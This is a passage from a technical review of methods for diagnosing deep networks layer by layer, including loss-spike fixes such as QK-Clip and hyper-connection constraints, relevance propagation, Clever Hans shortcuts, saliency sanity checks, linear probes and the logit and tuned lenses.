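Their study also tested whether gradient consistency and growth in the weight norm since the start of training improve predictions of final accuracy made from the loss and accuracy curves. To measure gradient consistency, they randomly sampled up to 200,000 weights and divided each weight's mean gradient over up to 40 batches by the standard deviation of that gradient across the batches. Adding both measurements increased the explained share of variance in final accuracy by 0.060 for ResNet-18 on the photographs, but by only 0.005 for the fully connected network on pictures of clothing.

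Both of those measurements cover the whole network. The only measurement from a particular layer was the share of inactive outputs in the second-to-last layer, and it ranked near the bottom in importance. This is not a fair test of per-layer logging, because Naik and colleagues took the measurement only once, over three batches, and it counts zeros rather than dead units. A layer with half its units dead gives the same number as a healthy layer in which every unit is off half the time.

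La, Ugail and colleagues (2026), in *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, start from individual layers and borrow their methods from the study of brain signals. After every epoch they averaged all the activations in each of four layers, which gave four series with one point per epoch. For each series they estimated the Hurst exponent $H$, which describes how fluctuations grow with the length of the time window. A value of 0.5 means that successive changes are unrelated, and a higher value means that they tend to persist. They then averaged the four exponents and converted the result into an "integration" score:

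$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right)$$

The target of 0.7 comes from recordings of waking brains. A second score, metastability, is high when the layers keep moving in and out of step. A combined index weights the two scores equally.

Six networks trained on a task with 10 image categories had average integration scores between 0.83 and 0.98, and three trained on a task with 100 categories scored between 0.06 and 0.30. La and colleagues suggest that the score reflects the difficulty of the task. But no architecture appears in both groups, and the runs on the harder task lasted 55 to 58 epochs, compared with 25 to 38 on the easier one, so the architecture or the length of the series could equally explain the gap. The formula also magnifies modest differences in $H$, since an $H$ of 0.65 scores 0.88 and an $H$ of 0.45 scores 0.04. When the target was moved from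 0.7 to 0.5, the networks trained on the harder task scored higher.

The combined index might give early notice that a network has finished learning. In DenseNet-121, an image network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, the index's volatility settled below 0.30 at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. With a threshold of 0.25, it settled at epoch 24, two epochs after accuracy levelled off. The index could not have given this notice during training, because calculating it requires the highest and lowest values of the finished run. La and colleagues trained each network once and call the work exploratory. Although their index starts from measurements of individual layers, it merges the four layers into a network-wide measurement.

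### Growing attention logits in Kimi K2

Developers of large language models have used simpler measurements to trace faults to a layer and repair them, which none of these studies did. The Kimi Team, for example, trained a test model with Muon. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network for each token, in this case 9 billion of its 53 billion parameters. The largest attention logit soon passed 1,000. In the team's experience, logits that large usually lead to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and occasionally make a run diverge.

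Only a small number of heads had exploding logits, so the team repaired those heads and left the others alone. Their method, QK-Clip, compares each head's largest logit $S$ with a threshold $\tau$ after every update. If $S$ is higher, it shrinks the head's query and key weights:

$$W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_k$$

If the threshold is 100 and the logit is 400, the clip halves both sets of weights, which brings the logit back to 100. The full model uses a compressed form of attention in which all the heads in a layer share one part of their keys. The clip leaves that shared part unchanged and shrinks the matching part of the head's query by the full factor $\tau/S$. It shrinks the parts of the query and key that belong only to that head by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ each, as above. Normalising the queries and keys is a more common remedy, but it wasn't an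 option here because compressed attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

The team then trained the full model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* reports no loss spikes. The largest logit quickly rose to the cap of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when it began to settle at lower values without a change to the cap.

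QK-Clip is convincing as engineering, but the run without it was the 53-billion-parameter one, and the trillion-parameter run used it from the start. Nobody can tell how many spikes it prevented without a second large run that differed only in lacking the clip. The data, the learning rate or luck may have prevented some of them, and the logits might have come down without the clip.

Comparing training with and without QK-Clip is more practical on smaller models. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a self-driving system's vision model both ways, using a clipping threshold of 1,000, and reports loss spikes only without QK-Clip. *Musec* (2026) compares optimisers on small language models. Its results are less favourable to QK-Clip, though it also proposes a rival method. At a moderately high learning rate, clipping improved on plain Muon, but the validation loss still oscillated. At the highest learning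 rate, plain Muon failed to converge at any of the three model sizes, while the clipped version failed at two and ended with a much worse loss at the third. Evidently QK-Clip helps, but growing logits are not the only source of instability.

In the *Musec* comparison, the loss also spiked briefly near step 400 with every optimiser, when the training schedule raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the attention window. Someone who saw only the layer measurements could easily have blamed a layer for the spike.

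### Loss spikes in OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI had more trouble finding a single cause for the loss spikes in its language model OLMo-0424, which were frequent and became more so in larger versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the model's successor, describes two warning signs in the gradient norm: sharp jumps, often shortly before a loss spike, and a slow rise over the whole run.

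*K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters (unrelated to Kimi K2), found such warnings less useful. It modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step. After accounting for how recently and how often the run had spiked, and how long ago it had restarted, the gradient norm gave little warning. Both observations could be right. If spikes cluster, a gradient norm still raised by one spike will often precede the next, but it will add little to an analysis that already accounts for recent spikes.

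When the OLMo team looked at the batches in which spikes occurred, they found many long passages that repeated the same short sequence of tokens. The team compared two runs, one with these passages masked out of the loss and one without masking. Masking removed many of the gradient spikes but had no effect on the slow rise. The passages alone weren't enough to cause a spike, since one that produced a spike in a large model might not do so in a smaller model, or in the same model after the team had shuffled the data.

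For the layers themselves, the team measured how much signals grow or shrink between the first layer and the last. They passed 50 documents through an untrained model, averaged the activations at each end into vectors $v$ and $v'$, and computed a growth exponent:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\log\frac{\|v'\|}{\|v\|}$$

They also measured the gradients this way. An exponent of zero means that the signal keeps its size from layer to layer, and a gain of 0.9 per layer gives an exponent of −0.105. The old model started its later layers with smaller weights. Drawing every initial weight with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead preserved the scale better, and training became more stable. De and Smith found that small initial contributions from residual branches help very deep image networks, so the best starting scale probably depends on the rest of the design.

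OLMo 2 trained smoothly, but it combined eight changes. The team filtered the data, changed the starting weights, altered the normalisation in three ways, added a penalty on large output scores, and adjusted two optimiser settings. Apart from the filtering, the training data also differed from the earlier model's. Some of the changes, including the masking, had separate experiments, but comparing the old and new loss curves can't show how much each change contributed.

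*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tests a similar change on its own in small language models. It compares five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same random seed and settings, except that only one had learnable scales in its normalisation layers. The runs with learnable scales had far fewer of the fast spikes that appear early in training and then subside. Removing the data linked to spikes worked less well. Masking high-loss tokens, just 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn worse, and skipping the batches that triggered spikes only delayed the next ones. OLMo 2 had also dropped a normalisation without learnable parameters, so the paired runs lend some support to that part of its fix. Franke and colleagues suspect that learned scales also amplify the outputs of later layers, which would be a drawback of using them.

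Spike counts also depend on what developers include. When a run goes wrong, they often restart from an earlier checkpoint, and the published loss curve may leave out the abandoned stretch. The *K2-V2* developers included those stretches in their count, flagging every step where the loss was far above its recent values, and found most of the spikes in the first 40% of training. If a report has no such count, a smooth curve may come from a stable run or from one that was restarted from before a spike.

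### Amplification in hyper-connections

DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections comes closest to a matched test at scale. Hyper-connections split the residual stream into several parallel streams, four in this case, and let every layer mix them with a learned matrix $H_l$:

$$x_{l+1} = H_l\,x_l + \text{the layer's contribution}$$

An ordinary residual network has one stream, and $H_l$ is the identity, so the stream passes through unchanged. When the $H_l$ are learned matrices, the streams are multiplied by the product of those matrices, which brings back the compounding that residual connections had removed. For example, suppose there are two equal streams and every layer adds a fifth of each to the other. Both grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer, so after 44 layers they are about 3,000 times larger.

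In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found amplification of about this size in a model with 27 billion parameters. Its loss surged around step 12,000, while the gradient norm was unstable. To find the source, they multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and took the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which gives the worst-case growth of the forward signal. The largest such sum in any column gives the worst-case growth of the gradient. These gains peaked near 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary residual connection.

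The repair requires every mixing matrix to have no negative entries, and each row and column to sum to 1. Such a matrix can move signal from one stream to another but can't increase the total. Multiplying two of them gives another matrix of the same kind, so this holds at any depth. The program makes the entries positive and then rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Because 20 rounds leave a small error, the largest gain across layers was about 1.6 rather than exactly 1.

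Xie and colleagues compared three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model: one with ordinary residual connections, one with plain hyper-connections and one with the repair. The repaired version trained without the surge and finished with a loss 0.021 below that of the ordinary version, but took 6.7% longer to train. DeepSeek has since adopted the design, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that plain hyper-connections frequently became unstable when its developers stacked many layers.

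This case supports a stronger conclusion than Kimi K2's because there is a model of the same size without the repair. The instability very likely disappeared because of the repair and not because of a difference in scale. The comparison does not quite prove that the gain caused the instability, because the repaired version also restricts how each layer reads from and writes to the streams, and the effects of these changes were not separated.

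The untreated model also did better than its loss surge and gain of 3,000 would suggest. It beat the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks, scoring 48.9 against 43.8 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example. The repaired version scored 51.0 on those tasks but was slightly behind the untreated one on competition mathematics, at 26.0 against 26.4. The measurements had revealed a real fault, but anyone who abandoned hyper-connections because of it would have kept the ordinary model, which was weaker.

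## Visualising and attributing what a layer has learned

Training logs don't record what a layer responds to, so they could look normal even if a layer had learned to detect the hospital's stamp. Finding this requires examining what the activations represent, either by turning them back into images or by tracing a prediction back to what it depended on.

### Pictures of what a layer responds to

The first layer's filters in an image network can be viewed as pictures, because each is a small grid of colour values. Filters in later layers act on the channels below them and don't form recognisable pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) addressed this by running the network's operations in reverse. They chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked down to the pixels one layer at a time. Many image networks shrink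 their channels by keeping only the largest value in each small region, so the reverse pass puts that value back in its original position, recorded during the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU, and finally the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result looks like a fragment of the original image that contains the structures that activated the chosen unit. For instance, one channel in the fifth layer responded strongly to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that they all had grass in the background.

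Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to the network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to win the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They found two faults. The first layer's filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer's projections contained aliasing, the false patterns that result from sampling an image too sparsely. They traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves at each step. They therefore cut the stride from four pixels to two and the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7.

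The new projections were cleaner, and the new network was more accurate than the paper's replication of the old one. On validation images, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses 16.5% of the time, down from 18.1%, and the top guess was wrong 38.4% of the time, down from 40.5%.

This is one of the clearest early cases of looking at a layer, changing it and getting a better network. But it doesn't establish that the faults in the pictures limited the old network's accuracy. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the stride together, and also connected three later layers more densely than Krizhevsky had. Halving the stride makes the first layer apply its filters at about four times as many positions, and the extra computation might have helped regardless of how the projections looked. They also widened the three middle layers, which reduced the top-five error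 further, to 16.0%, but they cite no visual evidence for that change.

They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters had grown until they dominated the rest, so they began scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. They call this step crucial but give no error rate for a network trained without it.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticises such work in general because the interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. Zeiler and Fergus did run one check that does not rely on such inspection, in which they slid a grey square across the input image. When the square covered the structure in a projection, the corresponding activation dropped sharply. But the same test also showed that a layer's strongest activation may have little to do with the prediction. In a photograph of a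 car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to some text on the car, while the classifier's confidence depended most on the wheel.

### Passing a prediction's score backwards

Relevance propagation starts from the prediction and works backwards. The program runs the network forwards, then distributes the output score among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives from above to the units below, apart from any share that goes to bias terms. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation rule to the law that the current entering a junction in a circuit must also leave it.

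Several formulas satisfy the rule. A common one gives unit $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from it to unit $k$ in the layer above, $w_{jk}^+$ is the same weight with negative values replaced by zero, and $\gamma$ is a number the user chooses. With $\gamma = 0$, each unit simply gets a share in proportion to what it put in.

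Suppose the X-ray network has two inputs, a shadow $x = 1$ and a stamp $z = 1$, and two hidden units:

$$h_a = x + 3z = 4, \qquad h_b = 2x = 2, \qquad y = 0.5\,h_a + h_b = 4$$

The score to distribute is 4. Each hidden unit contributed 2 to it, so each receives a relevance of 2. The shadow supplied a quarter of $h_a$ and the stamp three quarters, so $h_a$ passes 0.5 to the shadow and 1.5 to the stamp. All of $h_b$ came from the shadow, which gets another 2. The shadow's relevance is then 2.5 and the stamp's is 1.5, which again add up to 4. The stamp accounts for 37.5% of the score, and removing it would lower the output by 1.5. In a larger network, an input's relevance only approximately matches the change in output when that input is removed, because removing it switches some ReLUs on or off.

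The choice of $\gamma$ matters when contributions have opposite signs. If two units contribute 3 and −2 to a sum of 1, then $\gamma = 0$ assigns them 300% and −200% of the relevance, while $\gamma = 1$ assigns them 150% and −50%. Practitioners often use different formulas at different depths, so the result depends on their choices as well as on the network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation usually produces a heat map over the input pixels and uses the layers only to compute it. It cannot rank the layers of a plain chain by importance, because the conservation rule keeps the total relevance the same at every layer (4 in the example). To learn something about a hidden layer, the user has to stop the procedure there and add up the scores of the units that represent some concept. In the example, stopping early leaves a relevance of 2 on each hidden unit, which does not show that one of them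 mostly represents the stamp, so the user has to find that out another way.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic until an investigation in 1907 found that he was reading his questioner's body language. Researchers use his name for models that rely on misleading features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats this reliance as a form of shortcut learning.

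The best-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They computed heat maps for a classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs and found that it recognised many horses by a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

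The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design built on hand-crafted image features, although people often cite it as an example from deep learning. A deep network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and its decision barely changed when the researchers cut out the tag. But deep networks can also rely on such marks. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to separate the PASCAL horses from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the network's heat maps highlighted the watermarks.

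Lapuschkin and colleagues' own deep network had a different fault. It had learned to treat a blue border as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so the program padded the borders of the others, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed the fault when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by eye, but found it with spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heat maps so that a person can look at a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. Such a search is practical because relevance propagation is fast. Samek and colleagues computed 204 heat maps a second for VGG-16 with it, compared with 2.4 with a sliding square.

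### Finding the feature in a layer and suppressing it

A spurious feature does not always make a layer's activations look unusual. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, then searched the trained network's activations for outliers. The search did no better than chance at picking out the patched pictures. When they instead put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled those as aeroplanes, as a malicious attacker might, the same search identified them perfectly. A correctly labelled aeroplane picture with a patch still looks like an aeroplane, so there is no reason to expect its activations to stand out.

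Grouping relevance scores from hidden layers was more successful. In VGG-16, the laptop class split into clusters most clearly at the input, where one cluster consisted of repeated images of the same digitally rendered laptop lid. The swimming-trunks class split most clearly at the fourth layer of the convolutional part. The two clusters that stood out most there contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third, which consisted of bare male torsos, revealed a misleading feature, so a person still has to decide which clusters are a problem.

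Once someone has labelled the pictures that contain the artefact, a linear probe trained on a layer's activations finds the direction $v$ that best separates them from the clean ones. Anders and colleagues use that direction in two ways. The cheaper way replaces every activation vector $a$ in the layer with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar{a})$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar{a}$ is the average over clean pictures. If clean pictures average 0.2 along $v$ and a picture with the artefact scores 3, the correction sets it to 0.2 and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. This needs no retraining of the network. The other way adds the artefact to pictures of every class and continues training, so that it no longer helps to predict any one of them. When they do this inside a layer, they freeze that layer and everything before it. The network goes on representing the artefact, and the later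 layers learn to disregard it.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from an experiment on handwritten digits by Anders and colleagues, who trained each network with a fifth of one digit's images in a distinctive colour. All the networks scored about 99% on a test set with the same share of coloured images. When every test image was coloured, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, because they classified every digit as the one they had seen in that colour. After further training with colour spread over all ten digits, every network scored nearly the same on the fully coloured test set as on the original one.

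In that experiment they added the colour to the images themselves. They tested corrections inside a layer on VGG-16 with ImageNet. One artefact was the mannequin head that often appears in pictures of stoles. On a normalised scale, the network gave the correct class an average score of 0.91 and "stole" 0.11. Adding the mannequin direction to the fourth layer's activations changed the scores to 0.48 and 0.53. Projecting that direction out brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11, and hardly affected the scores of unaltered pictures. In the digit networks, accuracy fell considerably when they projected out a random direction instead, so the benefit depends on finding the right direction.

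This test is partly circular, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. They inserted the artefact by adding $v$ and then corrected it by removing $v$, which would work even if $v$ stood for something else. They used heat maps to check what $v$ stood for, and in some cases it wasn't the artefact. For example, one artefact was rounded picture corners in the stole class, but all the pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Correcting the fourth layer reduced the relevance of the corners, but correcting the tenth mostly reduced the relevance of the stole, which the network was supposed to recognise.

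Simple artefacts with a fixed position were easiest to remove at the input, while complex ones, such as the mannequin head, were easiest to remove at the tenth layer. The best layer for a correction is therefore the one where the feature is easiest to isolate, and that layer is not necessarily faulty.

### Heat maps that survive randomised layers

All this relies on heat maps reflecting what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down, and recomputing the heat map at each stage. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. If the heat map stays the same, it can't be showing anything learned in the weights that were replaced.

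Randomising the layers barely changed the pictures produced by two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. The pictures from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, as they should. When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the originals almost at once.

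The multiplication explains the outline. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in every map. Relevance propagation has the same problem, because in a ReLU network without biases the formula above with $\gamma = 0$ gives exactly the gradient times the input. (In the X-ray example, the gradient for the shadow is 2.5 and the input is 1.) Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that reverse projections like Zeiler and Fergus's can partly reconstruct the input even through random weights, so a crisp projection is weak evidence that a layer has learned anything. This affects Zeiler and Fergus's diagnosis less than it might seem, because they viewed the first layer's filters directly and compared the second layer's projections between two networks.

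Some researchers have responded by repairing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that relevance propagation preserves the bird's outline after several blocks are randomised, and proposed a modified version that loses much of that outline. Heat maps can also be tested against the network's behaviour. Samek and colleagues deleted pixels in order of relevance and found that the prediction collapsed much faster than with a random order. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the Clever Hans findings in a similar way by moving the tag and changing the padding, and the predictions changed accordingly. I think the objection counts mainly against reading a single heat map by eye.

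The randomisation check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model actually uses. But passing the check shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and such maps can still highlight the wrong regions.

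### Following features through training

Researchers can apply the same tools to checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Zeiler and Fergus found that features in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. Someone who inspected the upper layers at epoch 20 might have mistaken incomplete training for a fault. However, Zeiler and Fergus's pictures show only the strongest activation for each channel, so a sudden change can simply mean that a different image now activates the channel most strongly.

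Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar with heat maps for a network learning the video game Breakout. Across six training runs, relevance concentrated first on the ball, then also on the paddle, and finally on the corners where a skilled player digs a tunnel. The heat maps show how the whole network's use of its input changed, but not which layer the change occurred in.

Sparse autoencoders can follow features inside a layer, but training them separately on different checkpoints produces separate lists of features that someone then has to match. A crosscoder removes this step by learning one shared dictionary from several checkpoints at once. Each feature has an output vector for every checkpoint, and changes in the vector's length across checkpoints indicate when the feature emerged or faded. A long vector means that the layer represents the feature, but not necessarily that later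 layers use it.

Networks for side-channel analysis are simple enough to study without a dictionary. They recover secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption during encryption. As a defence, many chips XOR each secret byte with a random mask and handle the mask and the masked byte separately, so an attacker needs information about both.

*It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025) examined fully connected networks that had learned to do this. On one dataset, performance was flat at first, rose between epochs 15 and 40, levelled off, and rose again between epochs 70 and 85. After the first rise, the network could distinguish secret bytes with many ones from those with few. In a plot of the first layer's activations along the two directions in which they varied most, secret bytes with many ones lay along one diagonal and those with few along the other.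 We would expect this pattern if each direction encodes the number of ones in one of the two hidden bytes. When both hidden bytes have many ones or both have few, their bits mostly match, so the secret has few ones.

After the second rise, the plot was a grid of alternating even and odd counts with about nine steps, one for each possible number of ones from zero to eight. The network had learned that the secret's count is odd exactly when one hidden count is odd and the other is even.

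Karayalçin and colleagues then tested whether the network used this structure. They fixed one direction near a corner of the grid, as if that byte contained no ones, and the output followed the other byte. This let them recover the masks without being given them and see when the chip leaked each one. The test is much stronger evidence than a picture alone, but they studied only small networks whose attacks had succeeded, on a task whose structure they already understood.

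*I Know What Your Layers Did*, published in January 2026, examines the layers themselves and also investigates why some networks fail to combine the two bytes. It uses perceived information, a lower bound on how much the data reveal about a secret value, to find where in a network the relevant features form and where the irrelevant ones disappear. An evaluator can use the results to identify which masks a network exploits and give the chip's designers more than a pass or fail result. An engineer could use the same measurement to distinguish a network that loses one of the bytes from one in which both reach a layer but are not combined. But a layer can hold information that later layers never use, so showing that the prediction depends on a mask found in a layer still requires an intervention like Karayalçin and colleagues'.

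## Probes that test what can be read from each layer

The most direct way to find out whether a layer's activations hold some piece of information is to try to predict it from them. A linear probe does this with a linear classifier. An experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it, records the activations $h_l$ of layer $l$, and fits the classifier

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_l h_l + b_l)$$

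to the labels. Here $p_l$ holds a probability for each possible label, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities in the same way as in attention. Only the probe's own weights $W_l$ and $b_l$ change, so the measurement leaves the network as it was. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples and repeats the procedure for every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

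Probe accuracy can rise with depth because later layers put information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't add information about the input, since each layer computes its output from the previous one. For example, in the side-channel studies of masked chips, a secret bit is 1 if two hidden bits $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they match. If a layer outputs $a$ and $b$, a linear classifier gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common. If the next layer computes $u = a + b$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the secret bit equals $u - 2v$, so a linear probe scores 100%.

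A flat stretch is harder to interpret, and isn't a fault in itself. The layers may be redundant for this label, or they may be rearranging the activations in a way that becomes useful only in later layers. In some image classifiers, a flat stretch at the end is part of a tail pattern, in which the activations also vary along far fewer directions. A falling curve isn't a fault in itself either. It means that the layers have either discarded the information or put it into a form that a linear classifier can't use.

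### Separability with depth, and a block that training skipped

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for monitoring and debugging networks. They applied them to ResNet-50, a residual image network that someone else had already trained on ImageNet. An early layer can output hundreds of thousands of numbers, too many for a practical probe over 1,000 classes, so they reduced each channel to a single number. The probes' error on validation images fell almost without interruption:

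| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The later probes had more input features, which might explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because the error also fell within each group of blocks, where the number of channels stays the same. The clearest drop was from 77% to 51%.

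Alain and Bengio found a similar pattern in Inception v3, another ImageNet network, after it had trained for about two weeks. This time they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. The smooth rise surprised them because the training loss requires the classes to be linearly separable only at the last layer.

In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the random layers reduced probe error from 8% to 2% before any training, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. An increase in probe accuracy is therefore evidence that a layer has learned something only if the accuracy exceeds what the same layer achieves with random weights.

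In their best-known diagnosis, Alain and Bengio probed a network that they had designed to fail. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far too many for handwritten digits, and could not be trained in the ordinary way. Adding a skip connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through that half. A falling loss would not have revealed this, nor would a check for zero weights, since the weights in the unused half weren't zero.

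The probes located the problem, but Alain and Bengio didn't try to fix it, nor did they remove the unused half to confirm that the network could do without it. They report readings from 2,000 batches into training, so a longer run might have brought that half into use. The readings also don't show whether the unused layers were unable to learn or didn't need to because the other half could already do the task.

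### Which classes a layer confuses

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAPHIC, a method that shows which classes a layer's probe confuses, which a single accuracy figure can't show. It fits a probe to each chosen layer at regular intervals during training and records how often the probe mistakes one class for another. It represents these mistakes as a graph in which each class is a node, and an arrow from one class to another represents the share of examples that the probe misclassifies in that direction. A standard algorithm from network science then groups the classes that the probe confuses with each other more often than chance would predict.

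The probe can learn from the true labels $y$, from the labels $\tilde{y}$ that the network itself predicts, or from a mixture:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z, y) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(z, \tilde{y})$$

Here $z$ is the probe's output and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The probe tests how well a linear classifier can separate the real classes at that layer when $\lambda = 1$, and how well it can predict the network's own answers, including its mistakes, when $\lambda = 0$.

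Fröhlich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. After one epoch, when accuracy was 3%, the probe on the last stage assigned many images to a few classes, such as "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". These classes changed when the training images came in a different order, even with the same starting weights. An engineer might have mistaken this temporary effect of data order for a fault. By epoch 26, groups such as people, trees and animals had formed, and by epoch 71 they were more distinct.

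Some of the remaining confusions came from the data. At the second of the network's four stages, the probe often classified flatfish as men, but not men as flatfish, because many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding the catch. The finished network also confused maples with oaks. Most of the maples pictured have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks are green. Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured ten pictures to test whether leaf colour was responsible. The network then correctly classified a maple it had previously classified as an oak, and its oak score fell for every recoloured oak. Ten pictures are a small sample, but recolouring tests the suspected cause directly, which the graph alone doesn't do. The labels "boy", "girl" and "baby" were themselves ambiguous, and 31 people who labelled the same pictures confused the classes in similar ways.

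GRAPHIC finds misleading features only when they cause mistakes. It would miss a watermark that appears on every test picture of a horse. Relevance maps can reveal such a watermark because they also cover correct answers. Fitting GRAPHIC's probes also takes extra computation, and a person has to work out what each confusion means.

The method also revealed an exception to the steady rise that Alain and Bengio reported. In a small image transformer, probes on the early layers improved at first and then got worse during training, while probes on the later layers kept improving. This happened with 4, 8 and 12 layers on CIFAR-100 and with 12 layers on a second dataset. The whole network classified its training images almost perfectly by the end, so the early layers were evidently not failing. They may have become worse at separating classes because some other representation was more useful to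 the layers above.

### Reading a language model's prediction early

Probes need labels that someone has chosen in advance, and, as Bau Lab points out in its teaching material on language models, the results may not reflect how the model does its own task. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, avoids the need for labels. A language model ends by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies this last step to the stream at an earlier layer:

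$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers contributed nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

The method works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was systematically biased towards some tokens. Its average prediction differed from the model's final average by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final averages of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

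The logit lens can be inaccurate at earlier layers because the later layers don't contribute zero on average. Suppose they add 3 to the logit of "the" whatever the input. The lens then understates the odds of "the" at every earlier layer by a factor of about 20 ($e^3$), even though the later layers never use the input to revise that prediction. The same feature can also point in different directions at different layers, while the unembedding matrix $W_U$ fits only the directions used at the last layer.

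The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The tuned lens fits $A_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer $l$ so that the prediction read from that layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and with much less bias. Fitting it to every layer took under an hour on eight GPUs.

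Belrose and colleagues found that questions Pythia 12B learned later in training also tended to need more layers. For each question in 11 multiple-choice sets, they counted the layers the model needed before its top answer stopped changing, and they used saved checkpoints to find the training step after which its final answer stopped changing. The two measures were positively correlated in every set, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Skipping the last layers would therefore probably do more harm on difficult questions than on easy ones.

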